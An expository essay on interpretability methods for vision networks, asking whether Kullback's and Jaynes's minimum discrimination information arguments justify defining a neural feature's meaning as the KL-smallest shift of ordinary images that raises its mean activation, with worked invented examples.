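# Can minimum discrimination information principles justify what a neural feature means?

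## Features, activations and the distance between distributions

Minimum discrimination information is a rule from statistics for revising a probability distribution. It starts with a distribution that describes how things ordinarily are and a condition that this distribution doesn't meet. The rule selects the distribution that meets the condition and departs least from the original. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the usual measure of departure in 1951. Kullback defended the rule for statistical inference, and the physicist Edwin Jaynes defended a closely related rule.

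*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) brought the rule into mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained neural networks by studying their internal parts. The paper proposes that understanding a part of a vision network means finding the smallest shift away from ordinary images that makes the part active. Whether the old arguments for the rule support this use depends on what the parts are, how one measures their activity, and what "smallest" means.

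### Neurons and features

A neural network for images takes in pixel values and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds the products and a constant and, in a common design, replaces a negative result with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that image. Engineers design the training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights, so nobody specifies what a particular neuron is for.

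Some neurons come close to tracking one recognizable thing, but many do not. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a neuron in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to the bodies of cars. AISafety.info, a website of introductions to AI safety, explains how to test whether such a neuron tracks a common theme such as sleekness. If it did, snakes and ferrets should excite it too, but the site reports that researchers who ran experiments of this kind found that only cats and cars did. Neurons that respond to unrelated things in this way are called "polysemantic".

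The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own pattern of activity across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but this causes little interference as long as only a few of the properties are present in any one input. A single neuron takes part in many patterns, so its activation mixes them.

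A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo the mixing. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a 512-neuron layer of a small language model. Write a for the list of 512 activations on some input. The SAE approximates it as

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction (a pattern across the 512 neurons), and each f is a number that gives the strength of that pattern on this input. One half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the f's from a. The other half, the decoder, stores the d's and rebuilds a. Training penalizes errors in the rebuilt version and also penalizes the total size of the f's, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. There can be many more directions than neurons: Bricken and colleagues trained versions with as few as 512 and as many as 131,072.

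Here, "feature" means a neuron or an SAE direction whose activation researchers take to track something in the input. Some authors prefer "latent" for the SAE's units because, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) remark in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, "feature" already refers to several different ideas. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they read the recurrence of similar features across models as a sign of the former. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the units an SAE finds depend on the data used to train it, which makes it harder to claim that those units are the network's basic parts.

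### Activation scores, and why features have no labels

The smallest-shift proposal needs one number per image, the activation score s(x), which measures how strongly the feature responds to image x. Vision networks divide an image into regions, and a feature has a separate activation in each. Zhou and colleagues studied a layer of DINOv3 that yields a 16-by-16 grid, so every feature has 256 activations per image. They reduce these to one by taking 0.3 times the largest plus 0.7 times the average, with negative values counted as zero. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) use the largest value for their image-level scores, but rank images by the average when they select examples for labelling.

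This choice can change which images rank highest. Suppose one photograph contains a small object that drives a single cell of the grid to 20 and leaves the other 255 at zero, while another contains a texture that puts every cell at 6. The object ranks higher by the largest value, 20 to 6, but the texture ranks higher by the average, 6 to 0.08. Under the 0.3 and 0.7 mixture they are nearly tied, at 6.05 and 6. Zhou and colleagues had sensible engineering reasons for adopting the mixture, which was more stable in practice and helped suppress repetitive textures. Still, their choice determines which images count as strongly activating before any principle of inference is applied.

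Nothing described so far gives the feature a name. The "cat" unit in a classifier's final layer has a label because people trained it on pictures they had marked as cats. An SAE's training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active units, neither of which involves labels, so its features are identified only by number. Zhou and colleagues describe features 81 and 9863 as heart-shaped and wing-like, and add that these descriptions are summaries for the reader with no ground truth behind them.

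A good score for the SAE also doesn't guarantee that its features make sense to people. Chiaburu and colleagues compared standard measures of SAE quality, such as reconstruction accuracy, sparsity and overlap between directions, with a test of explanations. In that test, a language model reads captions of image patches from five strongly activating images, along with the activations, and proposes a concept. A language model then uses the concept to predict activations on other images, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The standard measures did not correlate with one another or with this score. A feature's name therefore has to come from looking at inputs, and it depends on which inputs one looks at.

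### An invented feature

We will use a small example with made-up numbers from here on. Suppose only three kinds of image exist, and a feature responds to them as follows.

| Kind of image | Share of all images | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball on a court | 0.02 | 10 |
| Empty court | 0.08 | 4 |
| Everything else | 0.90 | 0 |

Here one column describes the feature's response completely. Nobody has that column for a real network, so researchers usually interpret a feature in one of two ways.

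### Reading a feature from its top images

The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through the network, sort them by activation score and look at the top few, say four or ten. If nine of the top ten contain a tennis ball, people call the feature "the tennis ball feature". The images are real photographs, so people can usually interpret them.

The highest-scoring images are extreme cases. In a collection of 1,000 photographs with the shares above, about 20 contain a tennis ball and about 80 show an empty court. The ten highest-scoring images all contain tennis balls, and the first empty court appears only after about the twentieth image. Yet four-fifths of the images that activate the feature show empty courts. Looking at more images helps because a longer list covers a wider range of activation strengths. It may also capture more of the concepts that a unit encodes, according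 to *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for separating the concepts in polysemantic neurons. But ranking images by activation gives no reason to stop at ten, or at a hundred.

The choice of dataset also matters. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which people gave the same internal direction very different meanings when they read top examples from different datasets. They also cite work in which arbitrarily chosen directions received plausible-looking explanations, which suggests that people are fairly good at finding a theme in any handful of examples.

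The evidence is also correlational. If every tennis ball in the collection lies on a court, the top images cannot show whether the feature responds to the ball or to the white lines around it. The method in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by artificially activating the feature while the network processes a blank white image, then having a language model connected to the network describe the result. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that even a visually coherent set of top images may not establish whether the feature has any causal influence on the model's later behavior.

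### Reading a feature from optimized images

The alternative is to generate an image. One starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. Olah and colleagues found this attractive because an optimized image contains what drives the activation, whereas a photograph also contains whatever happens to accompany it. For example, an image optimized without restrictions to activate a ball feature need not include a court.

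Without restrictions, however, this method generally produces an image full of fine, high-frequency patterns that excite the feature strongly but never occur in photographs. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) shows an image made to excite a classifier's "bell pepper" output. The classifier labels it a bell pepper, but no human would recognize it as anything.

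Researchers respond by penalizing unnatural-looking images, by blurring or jittering the image as it develops, or by requiring it to come from a model of real photographs. Olah and colleagues arrange these restrictions on a spectrum from no restriction to plain dataset search. Stronger restrictions give more realistic images but make it unclear how much of the image came from the feature and how much from the restriction.

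An optimized image also shows only a single extreme case. In *Feature Visualization*, the image optimized for one neuron had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several varied images for the same neuron, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward, so fur texture was a better description. The photographs that activated the neuron included one of a spoon whose texture and color resembled dog fur.

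In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) generated an optimized image for each class in the classifier Inception-V1 and compared the activity it caused, layer by layer, with the activity caused by photographs of the same class. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the two resembled each other about as little as the activity caused by photographs of unrelated classes. The resemblance rose only in the last third. The experiment covers one network and one style of optimization, so it does not show that every synthetic image is misleading, but it does show that an image can produce the right final activation through unusual activity in earlier layers.

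Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a function's extremes can reveal. Suppose we know the images on which a unit's activation is highest and lowest, and both values. If we guess the midpoint for every other image, each guess is wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule there is some network with the same two extremes on which the rule errs by at least that much. This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained network may behave far more regularly, but establishing that requires knowing more about the network than its extremes.

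### Distributions over images

Both methods use a selection of images to describe what a feature responds to. We can treat any such selection as a probability distribution over inputs, which assigns a probability to each possible image so that the probabilities add up to 1. The distribution for a top-ten list is spread over ten photographs, while the distribution for an optimized image puts all the probability on that image.

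A color image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and distributions over such lists strictly require probability densities and integrals. The example has only three kinds of image, so sums are enough. The reference distribution, p, is the distribution of ordinary images, and it assigns the three kinds probabilities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90.

The expected value of the activation is its average, with each kind of image weighted by its probability. Under p it is

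0.02 × 10 + 0.08 × 4 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.20 + 0.32 + 0 = 0.52.

The feature's average activation over a large random sample is 0.52, although no image has that activation. Empty courts contribute more to this average than tennis balls do, even though a tennis ball activates the feature two and a half times as strongly.

Now take a different distribution, q, in which court scenes are much more common: 0.20 for tennis balls, 0.30 for empty courts and 0.50 for everything else. Its mean activation is 2 + 1.2 = 3.2. To say how far q has moved from p, the smallest-shift proposal uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

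KL(q||p) = the sum over all images x of q(x) × log( q(x) / p(x) ).

For each kind of image, we divide the new probability by the old one and take the logarithm of the result. We then average these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities.

| Kind of image | q | p | q / p | log(q / p) | q × log(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball on a court | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 2.303 | 0.4605 |
| Empty court | 0.30 | 0.08 | 3.75 | 1.322 | 0.3965 |
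| Everything else | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.556 | −0.588 | −0.2939 |

The last column adds up to a divergence of 0.563 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, or 0.81 bits if the logarithms are to base 2. A single row can be negative, as the last one is, but the total is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same.

Suppose someone receives images drawn from q and has to decide whether they came from q or from p. Each image provides an average of 0.563 nats of evidence for q. Ten images provide an average of 5.63 nats, enough to move the person from even odds to about 280 to 1 in favor of q.

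KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. In the example, KL(q||p) is 0.563 and KL(p||q) is 0.377. The gap can be far larger. If q contains only tennis balls, as the top-ten list did, then KL(q||p) is ln(1/0.02), or 3.91 nats, but KL(p||q) is infinite because p gives some probability to empty courts and q gives them none.

Zhou and colleagues use the direction KL(q||p), which is infinite when q gives any probability to an image that p rules out. If we add a fourth kind of image to the example, colored static with an activation of 50 and zero probability under p, then any q that gives static some probability is infinitely far from p, however strongly the static excites the feature. The formula contains only probabilities, so it doesn't account for what the images look like or which of them a person would find helpful.

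Here, finally, are three distributions with the same mean activation.

| Tennis ball on a court | Empty court | Everything else | Mean activation | KL divergence from p, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.32 | 0 | 0.68 | 3.2 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 1.54 |

Someone who saw images drawn from the second row would probably call this a tennis ball feature. Images from the third row contain no tennis balls, and the same person would call it a tennis court feature. Infinitely many other distributions have a mean of 3.2, and nothing in the feature singles out 3.2 as the target. If the feature means something about images, which distribution expresses that meaning, and what would justify choosing it?

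## The definition: the smallest shift that activates the feature

Zhou and colleagues answer this question with an optimization problem, which they call the KL-minimal soft-constraint (KLSC) principle. They want the distribution q that explains a feature to be faithful, meaning it concentrates on images that activate the feature strongly, and interpretable, meaning people can make sense of images drawn from it. They argue that q should stay close to the reference distribution p, in KL divergence, to keep the images interpretable.

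These aims conflict. Seeking only activation could give a q made up of the high-frequency patterns that unrestricted optimization produces, while seeking only closeness would make q equal to p, and its images would have nothing to do with the feature. Under the KLSC principle, we set a level of activation and choose the distribution with the smallest KL(q||p) among those that reach it. Under what we can call the smallest-shift definition, this distribution gives the feature's meaning.

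This is Kullback's principle of minimum discrimination information (MDI), with activation as the condition the new distribution must meet. In their 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Zhou and colleagues do not connect the definition to that tradition, and they cite neither Kullback nor Jaynes. They cite textbooks by MacKay and Yeung for two standard inequalities about KL divergence and prove the main results themselves. Their case for the smallest shift therefore rests on the link between closeness and interpretability, not on Kullback's and Jaynes's reasons, which concern inference from evidence.

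One reason to ask for a whole distribution rather than a single image is that the most probable image under a distribution can be quite unlike typical samples from it. If we draw 100 independent numbers from a standard bell curve, the most probable list is 100 zeros, but a typical list lies at a distance of about 10 from it. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound that puts the chance of drawing a list within a distance of 5 below one in a million. They also show that optimizing an image under a penalty for unnaturalness is equivalent to finding the most probable point of a certain distribution, so an optimized image may also be unlike typical samples.

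There are two ways to constrain the activation level. A threshold constraint requires every image under q to have an activation above some cutoff c. A mean constraint requires only that the average activation under q reach a target m, so individual images may fall below it. Zhou and colleagues call these the hard and soft constraints, and the KLSC principle uses the soft one. They classify ordinary dataset search as using a hard constraint, since it keeps only the images above some activation.

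### The solution under a threshold constraint

Let A be the set of images with activation above c, and let p(A) be the share of ordinary images that belong to it. Any q that satisfies the threshold constraint gives zero probability to images outside A. One such distribution comes from deleting everything outside A and rescaling what remains:

r(x) = p(x) / p(A) for images in A, and 0 for all others.

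To compare r with the other candidates, take any q that satisfies the constraint. For an image in A, we can split the logarithm in the KL formula into two parts:

log( q(x) / p(x) ) = log( q(x) / r(x) ) + log( r(x) / p(x) ).

Inside A, r(x)/p(x) always equals 1/p(A). Averaging both sides under q therefore gives

KL(q||p) = KL(q||r) + log( 1 / p(A) ).

The last term is the same for every candidate, and KL(q||r) reaches its minimum of zero only when q is r, so r is the unique solution. Deleting and rescaling in this way is ordinary Bayesian conditioning on the event that the feature is active.

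In the tennis example, let "active" mean an activation above zero. Conditioning on the feature being active removes the images that show something else, which have total probability 0.90, and divides the other probabilities by 0.10. The resulting distribution gives probability 0.20 to tennis balls, 0.80 to empty courts and 0 to everything else. Its divergence from p is log(1/0.10), or 2.30 nats, and its mean activation is 0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × 4 = 5.2.

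*A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) describes the same link between conditioning and KL minimization. It writes the requirement that an event have probability 1 as a requirement that a function have an average of 1. The function equals 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it does not, so its average is 1 exactly when the event has probability 1. A threshold constraint is therefore also a mean constraint, but the quantity it averages records only whether the feature is active, not how strongly.

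### The solution under a mean constraint

Now let the average of s(x) itself reach a target m. If ordinary images already average m or more, p satisfies the constraint and the smallest shift is no shift at all. Otherwise, choose a positive number β (beta) and define the tilted distribution

t(x) = p(x) × exp( β s(x) ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(x) × exp( β s(x) ) over all images, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tilting multiplies the probability of each image by a factor that grows exponentially with its activation. It never gives probability to an image that p rules out.

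We can split KL(q||p) as before, with t in place of r. Since log( t(x)/p(x) ) equals β s(x) − log Z, every distribution q that has a finite divergence from p satisfies

KL(q||p) = KL(q||t) + β × (mean activation under q) − log Z.

If q meets the constraint, its mean activation is at least m, so its divergence from p is at least βm − log Z. If we choose β so that the mean activation under t is exactly m, then KL(t||p) equals βm − log Z, because KL(t||t) is zero. The tilted distribution therefore reaches the lower bound, and no other distribution does.

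We still need to find β. The mean activation under t increases with β, at a rate equal to the variance of the activation under t, so a computer can try a value, check whether the mean is too high or too low, and adjust β until the mean matches the target. Each target between the ordinary average and the highest activation that p allows has exactly one β. Zhou and colleagues note that in a real network, pixel values have fixed limits and activations vary continuously with them, so activations are bounded and Z is finite.

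Here are several tilted distributions for the tennis example.

| β | Tennis ball on a court | Empty court | Everything else | Mean activation | KL divergence from p, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 0.200 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 1.79 | 0.15 |
| 0.298 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 3.20 | 0.51 |
| 0.398 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 5.20 | 1.21 |
| 0.500 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 7.19 | 2.10 |
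| 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 9.92 | 3.82 |

The row with a mean of 3.2 is the MDI answer to the choice left open at the end of the previous section. Its divergence, 0.51 nats, is smaller than those of the three distributions compared there. But someone still has to choose the target mean, and that choice changes the mix of examples. At a mean of 1.79, empty courts are slightly more common than tennis balls, while at 7.19 there are about five balls for every empty court.

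As β grows, the tilted distribution concentrates on the most strongly activating images. Zhou and colleagues prove this for a finite collection of photographs, each weighted by exp(β s(x)). As β increases without limit, all the weight goes to the photograph with the highest activation, or is shared equally if there is a tie. The top-image method is therefore a limiting case of tilting when the reference distribution is a fixed dataset.

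The exponential solution is much older than its use on neural features. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, credits a general form of it to Kullback and later work by Kullback and Khairat, under the name "minimum discrimination information theorem". Csiszar also explains the geometry. For every q whose mean activation is exactly m,

KL(q||p) = KL(q||t) + KL(t||p).

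This resembles Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in the role of squared distance. The divergence from p to any other distribution on the target is the divergence from p to t plus the divergence from t to that distribution.

Zhou and colleagues use the same kind of decomposition to argue against methods that search for a text prompt and give it to an image generator. These methods can reach only the distributions that prompts produce. If none of these equals t, even the best prompt's distribution has a divergence that exceeds the minimum by at least its KL divergence from t. They also consider adding an outside objective, such as requiring the images to match a caption. The solution then has a second exponential factor for the caption. If the required match is closer than t already provides, the solution's KL divergence from t is positive. This is a reason to leave out the caption requirement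 when interpreting the feature, but it doesn't help in choosing the activation constraint.

### Two answers at the same activation

We can now compare the two constraints at the same mean activation, 5.2.

| Solution | Tennis ball on a court | Empty court | Everything else | Mean activation | KL divergence from p, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on "active" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 5.2 | 2.30 |
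| Tilting with β ≈ 0.398 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 5.2 | 1.21 |

Someone shown images from the conditioned distribution would probably say the feature responds to tennis courts, some with balls on them. Tennis balls are the most common subject in images from the tilted distribution, and a large minority of those images have nothing to do with tennis.

Both distributions are MDI solutions, each as close to p as its own constraint permits, so MDI gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The choice depends on what it means for a distribution to "activate the feature", which we have to decide before minimizing.

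### The case for the mean constraint

One of Zhou and colleagues' three arguments for averaging, "boundary bias", concerns images that barely pass the cutoff c. Under conditioning, the probability that an image's activation falls in a thin band just above c is roughly the band's width times the hazard rate, which is the density of activations at c divided by the share of images above c. When strong activations are rare, much of the conditioned distribution can lie near the cutoff. Tilting favors higher activations, so among images above the same cutoff, a smaller share lies in the band. The tennis example shows the same tendency, with empty courts making up 80% of the active images under conditioning and 27% under tilting.

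The 80% may not be a bias. Empty courts also make up 80% of the active images in the reference distribution, and conditioning preserves that proportion. Calling it a bias assumes that stronger activations represent the feature better. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues warn against relying on extreme activations, using a DINOv3 feature whose images show courts at low activation and tennis balls at high activation. Tilting shifts the balance from courts toward balls, the high-activation extreme. "Barely active" is also relative to the cutoff. If the cutoff admits only the top four images in a large dataset, even the fourth activates the feature more strongly than almost every other image.

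The argument from threshold instability concerns small changes to the activation cutoff. If we raise the cutoff enough to remove 1% of the images that had passed it, the new distribution gives those images zero probability, so KL(old||new) is infinite. It would be infinite however few images we removed. When we change β slightly, by contrast, the divergence between the old and new tilted distributions is about half the variance of the activation times the square of the change, so it shrinks to zero as the change does.

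The infinite value overstates the change, which removes only 1% of the images. The KLSC principle puts the revised distribution first, and in that order the same increase in the cutoff produces a divergence of only log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event, is also 0.01. The divergence is finite in this order because we have only removed images. If we lowered the cutoff instead, the revised distribution would contain images that the old one excluded, and the divergence would be infinite in this order too, even if those images made up only 1% of the revised distribution.

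Zhou and colleagues give the argument firmer support by comparing how fast each distribution changes, in total variation, as its mean activation rises. When activations follow a standard bell curve, the rate under tilting is about 0.40 per unit of mean activation for small changes. Under conditioning, the rate is at least 1.25 whenever the cutoff is at or above the average, and it increases as the cutoff rises. They prove this ordering only for the bell curve. In the tennis example, moving the cutoff past 4 makes the conditioned distribution jump from a mean of 5.2 to a mean of 10, because only tennis balls remain. Tilting passes through every mean in between. This is useful in practice because nobody knows the right target, and with tilting a small error in choosing it will not change the explanation much.

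### A test with four Gaussians

Zhou and colleagues checked these arguments on an artificial distribution over points in a plane. The reference distribution p has four equally likely, round Gaussian clusters centered at (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2), each with a standard deviation of 0.8. The activation score of a point depends only on its direction from the origin. The score is 0 in the direction of the upper-right cluster, 4 at a right angle to it and 8 in the opposite direction. By symmetry, the average score under p is 4.

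For targets of 5, 6 and 7, they adjusted the cutoff and β until both constraints gave the same mean activation. They then measured the share of points above the cutoff that were within 0.05 of it, the total variation distance from p, and the total variation distance between the distribution for each target and the one for a target 0.08 higher.

| Mean activation | Method | Share just above the cutoff | Total variation from p | Change when the target rises by 0.08 |
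|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Conditioning | 0.0103 | 0.203 | 0.0168 |
| 5 | Tilting | 0.0101 | 0.150 | 0.0126 |
| 6 | Conditioning | 0.0140 | 0.418 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | Tilting | 0.0104 | 0.314 | 0.0147 |
| 7 | Conditioning | 0.0186 | 0.620 | 0.0346 |
| 7 | Tilting | 0.0083 | 0.510 | 0.0187 |

Tilting does better on every measure at every target. The difference in boundary mass is negligible at a mean of 5, but at a mean of 7 tilting puts less than half as much mass there. The differences in stability and distance from p are clear at every target. Because the test uses points in a plane rather than pictures, it shows how the two constraints behave mathematically but cannot show which one helps people understand a feature.

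The KLSC principle also does not minimize total variation. In the tennis example, the tilted distribution with a mean of 5.2 has a total variation of 0.52 from p. We could reach the same mean with a total variation of 0.47 by leaving empty courts at 0.08, raising tennis balls to 0.49 and lowering "everything else" to 0.43. The smallest shift therefore depends on the measure of distance, even when the feature, the reference distribution and the target are fixed.

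### The interpretability gap

The remaining argument for the mean constraint is a theorem. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for any conditioned distribution, the tilted distribution with the same mean activation is at least as close to p in KL divergence, and strictly closer unless the two are identical. They call the difference an "interpretability gap" because in their framework the closer distribution is more interpretable.

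The conditioned distribution in the tennis example has a mean of 5.2, so it belongs to the set of distributions with a mean of at least 5.2. The tilted distribution is by definition the member of that set with the smallest KL divergence from p, so its divergence cannot exceed that of the conditioned distribution. By Csiszar's identity, the difference between the two divergences equals the KL divergence of the conditioned distribution from the tilted one, which is 2.30 − 1.21 = 1.09 nats.

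The result depends on using mean activation to decide when two distributions are equally faithful. Suppose we instead used the share of images that activate the feature, which is 0.62 for the tilted distribution. Among all distributions with that share, the closest to p keeps tennis balls and empty courts in their ordinary ratio of one to four, with probabilities of 0.12 for tennis balls, 0.50 for empty courts and 0.38 for the remaining images. Its divergence is 0.80 nats, less than the tilted distribution's 1.21, so the same one-step proof now shows a gap in the opposite direction. This revision is an example of Jeffrey conditioning, which gives an event a new probability and preserves the proportions inside and outside it. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, describe Jeffrey conditioning as a generalization of ordinary conditioning, and minimizing KL divergence as a further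 generalization.

Even if mean activation is the right standard, a smaller KL divergence makes an explanation better only if KL closeness is what makes images interpretable. Conditioning on the feature being active challenges that assumption. It keeps only ordinary images that activate the feature and preserves their relative proportions. The resulting distribution's divergence from p is log(1/p(A)), which depends only on how rare the active images are. For a feature that is active on one photograph in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats, yet those photographs may be easy to understand. The theorem therefore supports the mean constraint for someone who already accepts KL closeness as a measure of interpretability, but it gives no reason to accept that measure.

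## Kullback's and Jaynes's reasons for the smallest shift

Zhou and colleagues value closeness to p because they expect it to keep images interpretable. Kullback minimized KL divergence to test statistical hypotheses, and Jaynes minimized it to assign probabilities when the available information doesn't settle them. If either reason applies to features, it supports the smallest-shift definition even if closeness to p doesn't keep images interpretable.

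### Kullback: the distribution that is hardest to detect

Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, measured the difference between two populations by how hard it is to tell them apart from samples. On this view, KL(q||p) is the average evidence that one observation from q provides for q over p. Shore (1979), in *Minimum Cross-Entropy Spectral Analysis*, gives "expected weight of evidence" as one of its older names.

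Shore credits Kullback with first proposing minimizing this quantity, in the 1959 book *Information Theory and Statistics*. There, p is typically a hypothesis under test, and a sample's average differs from the one expected under p. Many distributions have the sample's average. Kullback compared p with the closest of them because that comparison is the most favorable to p. If even the closest one is easy to tell from p, the others are easier still, and the sample is strong evidence against p.

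In the tennis example, suppose each image we see from an unknown source shifts our odds between p and a rival distribution. The table gives the factor by which one image multiplies the odds in favor of each of the two rivals with a mean activation of 5.2.

| Kind of image | Rival: conditioning on "active" | Rival: tilting |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball on a court | 10 | 23 |
| Empty court | 10 | 2.1 |
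| Everything else | 0 | 0.42 |
| Average evidence when the rival is the source, in nats | 2.30 | 1.21 |

Two images from the conditioned distribution always raise the odds against p from even to 100 to 1. With the tilted distribution, this takes about four images on average, because many of them count in favor of p. No distribution with a mean of at least 5.2 is harder to detect in this sense.

The phrase "in this sense" matters because the calculation assumes that the images come from the rival, q. If they come from p, the average evidence for p is KL(p||q), and the distribution that minimizes it at a mean of 5.2 has 49% tennis balls, 6% empty courts and 44% other images. Kullback and Leibler also used the sum of KL(p||q) and KL(q||p), which treats the populations symmetrically. For features, KL(q||p) is the natural order because people look at images from q.

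Kullback's reason for picking the closest rival is harder to apply to neural features. It gives p the benefit of the doubt, but nobody interpreting a feature doubts that p describes ordinary images. Nor can we justify the choice by saying that images from a hard-to-detect distribution will look natural, because the best statistical test uses every difference in frequency, whether or not the images look unnatural. An ordinary photograph of a tennis ball counts 23 to 1 in favor of the tilted distribution. Both rivals consist entirely of ordinary photographs, and a test detects them because they show tennis too often. A person has to notice the same excess to learn what the feature responds to. The hardest distribution to detect is p itself, which has no such excess and so can't show what the feature responds to.

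Sufficiency, the other half of Kullback and Leibler's title, is more helpful here. A summary of the data is sufficient for telling q from p if the evidence depends on the data only through that summary. Kullback and Leibler proved that summarizing data never increases the information for telling two populations apart, and preserves all of it only when the summary is sufficient. For the tilted distribution, the logarithm of t(x)/p(x) is β s(x) − log Z, so the evidence depends on an image only through its activation score. The scores alone are therefore as useful as the images for detecting the tilted distribution. Tilting changes how often each activation level occurs, but not the relative proportions of images within a level.

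Suppose that four in five tennis balls are yellow, the rest are orange, and the feature has an activation of 10 on both. Tilting keeps the ratio at four to one. Replacing all the orange balls with yellow ones would leave the mean activation at 5.2 but raise the divergence from 1.21 to 1.31 nats. Someone who saw only yellow balls might conclude that the feature responds to yellow. Minimizing KL divergence rules out this kind of misleading difference.

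Conditioning and minimizing many other measures of divergence also exclude it, because they too leave images with the same activation in their ordinary proportions. The gap between 1.21 and 2.30 nats comes entirely from how often each level of activation occurs, which sufficiency doesn't determine. Kullback's work therefore supports keeping the ordinary proportions among images with the same activation, but it doesn't show that people should see the tilted mix of activations.

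### Jaynes: the least committal assignment

Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, was concerned with partial knowledge. Suppose all we know about a die is that its average roll is 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. Many sets of six probabilities have that average. For example, the die might show only fours and fives, half the time each, but adopting that answer would commit us to the claim that a six never comes up, and we have no evidence for it. Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the largest entropy,

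H(q) = − the sum over all outcomes x of q(x) × log q(x),

which is largest when the probabilities are equal and zero when one outcome is certain. For the die, this gives probabilities that rise steadily from 0.05 for a one to 0.35 for a six. Jaynes argued that any other choice would amount to "arbitrary assumption of information which by hypothesis we do not have", in a passage that Shore quotes. Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, puts the idea in terms of propositions: the maximum entropy distribution is the least committal about those that the evidence leaves undetermined.

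Maximizing entropy is a special case of minimizing KL divergence. If u gives each of n outcomes the same probability, then KL(q||u) = log n − H(q), so the distribution with the largest entropy is the one closest to u. Replacing u with another distribution p gives Kullback's principle.

The replacement changes the answer. If we started with the three kinds of image in the tennis example as equally likely, the closest distribution with a mean of 5.2 would have 39% tennis balls, 32% empty courts and 29% other images. If we start from the actual frequencies, it has 45%, 17% and 38%. The second distribution is less even than the first, so "least committal" now means making no change to p that the constraint doesn't require, rather than being as even as possible.

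For continuous quantities, whose entropy changes with the choice of coordinates, Jaynes compared distributions with a fixed background measure. But the smallest-shift definition needs a method for revising an arbitrary earlier distribution. Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, points out that Jaynes intended his method for assigning probabilities from constraints and a background measure, not for such revision. Later authors extended it to revision. Caticha defends the extension with a "Principle of Minimal Updating", by which people should change their beliefs only as far as new information requires, because earlier learning took work and remains valuable until something new makes it obsolete.

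*Why maximize entropy?* (Doyle, 1982) turns the warning against jumping to conclusions into a game. We know p and the required average, and we choose a distribution q. An opponent then chooses the "real" distribution, which must have that average and which generates an outcome x. We receive log( q(x)/p(x) ), so we gain if q gives x a higher probability than p does and lose if it gives x a lower one.

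If we choose the tilted distribution in the tennis example, our payment for an image is β s(x) − log Z. The average payment depends only on the mean activation, which the rules fix at 5.2, so we expect 1.21 whatever the opponent does. If we choose the conditioned distribution, the opponent can choose the tilted one, in which 38% of images have nothing to do with tennis. We gave those images zero probability, so our expected loss is unlimited. Doyle proved that the tilted distribution has the best worst case, and the argument works for any p. Topsøe's *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques* (1979) had already presented a game of this general kind as a common basis for maximum entropy and MDI.

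Doyle wondered whether the game was rigged to give the desired answer. In a note added two days later, Doyle reported a reason for paying by the logarithm. It is, at least roughly, the only payment under which a player who knows the real distribution always does best by naming it. Shore called the intuitive justifications for these methods weak because they start from what a measure of information should be like. Shore and Rodney Johnson instead wrote down consistency axioms for a method of taking new information into account.

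### What the interpreter of a feature already knows

Jaynes's argument would apply to the tennis example if we had to guess the contents of a sealed archive of images. Suppose its owner tells us that the mean activation in the archive is 5.2, and we know nothing else that sets these images apart from ordinary ones. A guess of 45% tennis balls, 17% empty courts and 38% other images then commits us to as little as possible. We would have good reason to make this guess, but it could still be wrong, because the mean would also be 5.2 if every image showed tennis and one-fifth of them contained balls.

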